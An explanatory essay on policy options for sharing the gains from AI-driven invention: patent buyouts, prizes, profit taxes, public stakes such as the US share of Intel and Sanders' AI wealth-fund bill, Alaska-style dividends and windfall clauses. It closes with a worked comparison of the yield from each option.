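In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), the economist Michael Kremer proposed that the government buy patents and let everyone use the inventions. Officials don't know what a patent is worth, so he suggested using an auction to set the price. Companies bid, and the government offers the inventor the value revealed by the bids plus a markup, since an invention is usually worth more to society than to its owner. To make companies bid seriously, the government sells a few of the patents it buys, chosen at random,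 to the highest bidder. It makes the rest free for anyone to use.

Suppose bidders value a patent at $100 million and the markup is 100 percent, so the government pays the inventor $200 million. If the government sells one patent in ten and makes the rest free to use, it gets back an average of $10 million per patent, and each purchase costs taxpayers an average of $190 million. Because the inventor can refuse the offer, the scheme should encourage research.

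France did something similar in 1839, without the auction. It gave pensions to Louis Daguerre and his late partner's son in exchange for the rights to the daguerreotype, an early form of photography. The government published the method, and photographers in many countries were using it within months. Daguerre had patented the method in England, so photographers there still needed a licence.

Buying patents spreads the use of an invention more than the income from it. If AI found the invention for $100,000, the patent's owner would still receive $200 million, but from taxpayers instead of customers. Kremer also recognized that freeing one drug could ruin the owner of a rival drug, and suggested putting close substitutes into the same random draw. That would be harder if AI produced hundreds of substitutes. A purchase also frees only what the patent covers, so manufacturers might still lack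 the production methods or the trial data.

A prize pays for a result, so it doesn't require a patent. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received a bonus on early doses and agreed to a low price for later ones. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. It is unclear how much of that the commitment caused. The first vaccines were already far along in development, so the money probably did more to get factories built than to get vaccines invented.

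Anyone who sets a prize has to guess what the work will cost. If the organisers offer $1 billion because they expect human researchers to spend $800 million, and AI does the job for $50 million, the winner makes a profit of $950 million. A company can also meet the stated target with a product of little use. The vaccine commitment reduced that risk by paying only for doses that countries ordered.

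### Taxing the profits

A profit tax applies whether a discovery is patented or secret, and whether a person or a machine made it. The US government taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. Shareholders bear much of the cost, although economists disagree about how much of it employees bear through lower pay.

The tax need not discourage research much if companies can deduct their costs immediately, as US law has allowed for domestic research since 2025. Suppose a company spends $50 million on research that later brings in $100 million. The deduction saves it $10.5 million in tax, so after tax the research costs $39.5 million and brings in $79 million. The company doubles its money with or without the tax. This works only if the company has other profits to deduct the cost from, which many start-ups don't.

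Norway uses the same principle to tax oil companies' profits at 78 percent. The companies keep drilling partly because the state also bears most of the cost through deductions. Profits from patents and trained models are harder to tax this way because a company can move their ownership to Ireland, which it can't do with an oil field. *The Missing Profits of Nations*, by Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, estimates that multinational companies shift 36 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens. Other estimates are lower but still large.

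Automation could also reduce tax revenue by shifting income from wages to profits. The United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its economic policy framework. If wages were taxed at 30 percent and profits at 15 percent, every $100 billion that moved from wages to profits would cost the government $15 billion. Anthropic lists higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possible replacements, but says it isn't ready to advocate any of them. OpenAI's proposals include higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. South Korea's prime minister has proposed linking a basic income to taxes on AI wealth, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*.

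Governments could tax AI use by the token, the unit of text that a model processes. Such a tax would be fairly easy to collect from companies that sell access to models, but for research it is a poor substitute for a profit tax, because a search that finds nothing may use as many tokens as one that finds a billion-dollar drug. Governments could also charge for permits to build data centres. In Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that such permits alone could pay for a larger welfare state.

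### The government as a shareholder

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025) reports that $5.7 billion of this came from grants Intel had won but not yet received, and the rest from a programme for secure defence chips. The stake is passive and carries no board seat. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the deal on grounds similar to those for his later proposal to take half of university royalties. "We think America should get the benefit of the bargain," he said, according to Fortune (2025).

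By April 2026 the US government's shares in Intel were worth about $36 billion, a gain on paper of almost $27 billion (Bloomberg Government, *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion*, 2026). Half of all university patent income would take about 20 years to add up to that much.

The result is less useful as a guide than its size suggests. The government bought at a discount worth roughly $1.9 billion. The other $25 billion came from a later rise in the share price, which would have benefited any buyer, and the price could have fallen instead. The Next Web's *US government’s Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* calls the gain accidental, because the administration wanted something in return for the grants, and notes that the administration has announced no plan to sell.

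Taxpayers still did better than they would have from grants alone, and the gain came from Intel's other shareholders, whose share of the company shrank. A public stake spreads rent only if the government receives the shares free, at a discount, or in return for something it would otherwise have given away, because a stake bought at the full market price is an ordinary investment.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the resulting fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year by distributing 5 percent of its value. Seven commissioners would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions they thought harmful. Sanders argues that the public should share in the wealth because AI is built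 on humanity's collective knowledge.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) raises practical objections to Sanders' bill. The bill covers any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, including owners of data centres and makers of advanced robots, so it would reach Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. Those companies would have to separate their AI business from everything else they do. The tax would also dilute the shares that ordinary people hold through pension funds.

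Axios also asks how the fund could pay out 5 percent a year when the bill forbids it to sell shares. To cover the payment with dividends, companies together worth $14 trillion would have to distribute $700 billion a year. Few fast-growing companies pay dividends close to 5 percent of their market value. Sanders's office adds that the companies would bear the losses if they lost value. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but a payment based on share prices would halve if those prices halved.

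A less noticed part of the bill would have the most serious effect on investment, because it would also give the government half of any shares a company issued later. A company raising money for a new data centre would have to give away one share for each one it sold. Unlike a truly one-time tax on existing wealth, this rule would tax every later attempt to raise capital. The bill has rules against moving offshore, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, but they would be less effective against a new company that started abroad.

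OpenAI's suggestion is much smaller. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company, with other leading American AI developers contributing the same share. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values OpenAI's stake at $42.6 billion. That is about $125 for each American, or roughly $6 a year if a fund paid out 5 percent annually. The talks were at an early stage in July, and the plan would probably need an act of Congress, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI запропонувала адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій компанії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report.

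The offer came days after Washington delayed one of OpenAI's models. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) observes that a government with shares would have a financial interest in whether to limit a release. The government already has such an interest because it taxes profits at 21 percent, but voters who received a dividend from OpenAI might notice a drop in its share price sooner than a drop in tax revenue.

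Others doubt the companies' motives. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the offer either rests on hype or is far too small to cover the damage. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of public stakes overlook the civic benefits. Those benefits presumably require some public influence over the companies, which a passive stake like the one in Intel doesn't provide.

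Some members of the public may gain sooner through public pension plans. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expects some of the biggest plans to benefit from the AI boom long before any of these proposals takes effect.

### What happens inside a wealth fund

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. It left open where the first money would come from. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, points to a source that Altman has proposed elsewhere. Companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after 28. Investors would know about the charge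 in advance, but they would pay it even in years when the company lost money.

OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and has offered grants to people who develop them. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) treats the paper as promotion by a company preparing to list its shares.

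The usual model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties and invests them around the world. It has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In most recent years, the dividend has been between about $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the payments had no detectable effect on total employment in Alaska, though more people worked part-time. Texas and New Mexico have used their funds mainly for education, according to Fortune (2026).

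Alaska is in a much easier position than a federal AI fund would be. The state owns the oil, so it collects a royalty, and producers can't move the drilling to another country. The fund can also draw about 5 percent of its average value each year because it is free to sell its assets. Even so, legislators often cut the dividend to pay for public services, and an AI fund would face the same pressure from an indebted federal government.

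Anthropic prefers individual investment accounts, partly funded with shares in AI companies. The government already gives accounts to newborn children, and Anthropic would extend them to working-age adults, starting with those most exposed to AI. The company admits the accounts would grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon. $1,000 growing at 7 percent a year becomes about $3,400 after 18 years.

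### Pledges to give away extreme profits

The windfall clause, first proposed in detail in 2020, is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. In one illustrative version, the company gives nothing until its yearly profit passes 0.1 percent of world output. It then gives 1 percent of any profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of any profit between 1 and 10 percent, and half of any profit above that.

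With world output at roughly $120 trillion, a company that made $200 billion in profit would give $800 million, and one that made $2 trillion would give about $171 billion. The money would come from shareholders and could benefit people everywhere, including in countries with no AI industry. The clause should have little effect on investment today, because investors consider such profits unlikely and would still keep most of them.

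That low cost also makes it easy to sign a clause and escape it later. A company could move its best model into a new firm that hadn't signed, or keep its profits below the threshold by spending them on expansion. Shareholders might also sue the directors for giving the money away. *England & Wales & Windfalls* is part of a series on whether the clause would hold up in seven common-law jurisdictions, but its author shelved the project in 2023.

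OpenAI came closest to adopting something like it. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake became worth $5 billion, the non-profit would get the other $4 billion. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap before it had produced any payment. The non-profit instead received an ordinary shareholding of about 26 percent, with a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. It can now benefit from moderate success too, but the investor in the example would keep the $4 billion.

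More recent pledges don't depend on extreme profits. According to Windfall Trust, Anthropic has promised $350 million for research and retraining, about 2 percent of its revenue in half a year. Its co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, though that doesn't include other shareholders' wealth. Voluntary payments can work when a few rich founders feel strongly about them, but companies usually pay little when their rivals pay nothing. The Cali Fund for genetic data, for example, has $7,085.

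### What each claim would raise from one product

Suppose a new product has $300 million in yearly sales and makes $100 million in profit after a 5 percent royalty to a university. The table compares what the public could collect.

| Claim | Yearly yield | If the discovery is secret or unpatented | If the profit is booked abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% profit tax | $21 million | Still works | May raise little or nothing |
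| 10% public shareholding | $7.9 million | Still works | Still works if the stake is in the parent company |
| Half of the 5% university royalty | $7.5 million | Usually fails, unless a contract requires payment | Still works if the licence covers the sales |
| Windfall clause | Nothing | Works once profits are large enough | Works if it counts worldwide profit |

The shareholding yields 10 percent of the $79 million left after tax, and only if the company pays all of that out in dividends. To raise as much as the tax does, the government would have to own about 27 percent of the company or receive 7 percent of sales in royalties. The government could collect all three at once, for a total of $36.4 million.

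Suppose the company now moves the whole profit to a country that taxes it at 15 percent. US law gives credit for foreign tax and applies a reduced rate to many foreign profits, so the US Treasury might collect nothing. The public shareholding would earn $8.5 million, slightly more than before, because the company would pay less tax. Shareholders gain from tax avoidance, which is a good reason for the public to hold shares in addition to levying a tax, but a poor reason to replace the tax with shares.

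Secrecy is most likely when an AI company discovers something about AI. A cheaper training method may have no patent, university licence or sales of its own on which to charge a royalty. It still raises the company's total profit, which the government can tax or, if it owns shares, receive part of as dividends. If the company spends that profit on new data centres, it pays less tax and no dividend, though the government's shares may become more valuable.

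The royalty has an advantage over the tax and the shareholding when profits are low, because the company owes it on sales. For the same reason, the royalty doesn't grow just because AI cuts costs. If production became $50 million a year cheaper and the price didn't change, the tax would yield $31.5 million and the shareholding $11.9 million, while the government's half of the royalty would stay at $7.5 million.

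Competition could spread far more of the returns than any of these claims could. If a rival's substitute forced the price down by a third and sales volume stayed the same, customers would save $100 million a year, nearly three times what the government could collect from all three claims together. The company would make no profit, so there would be no tax or dividend. That would be bad if the company still had to pay for a costly trial, but good if AI had found the invention for very little. Customers in countries that own no AI companies would also save money, whereas they would receive nothing from an American tax or wealth fund.
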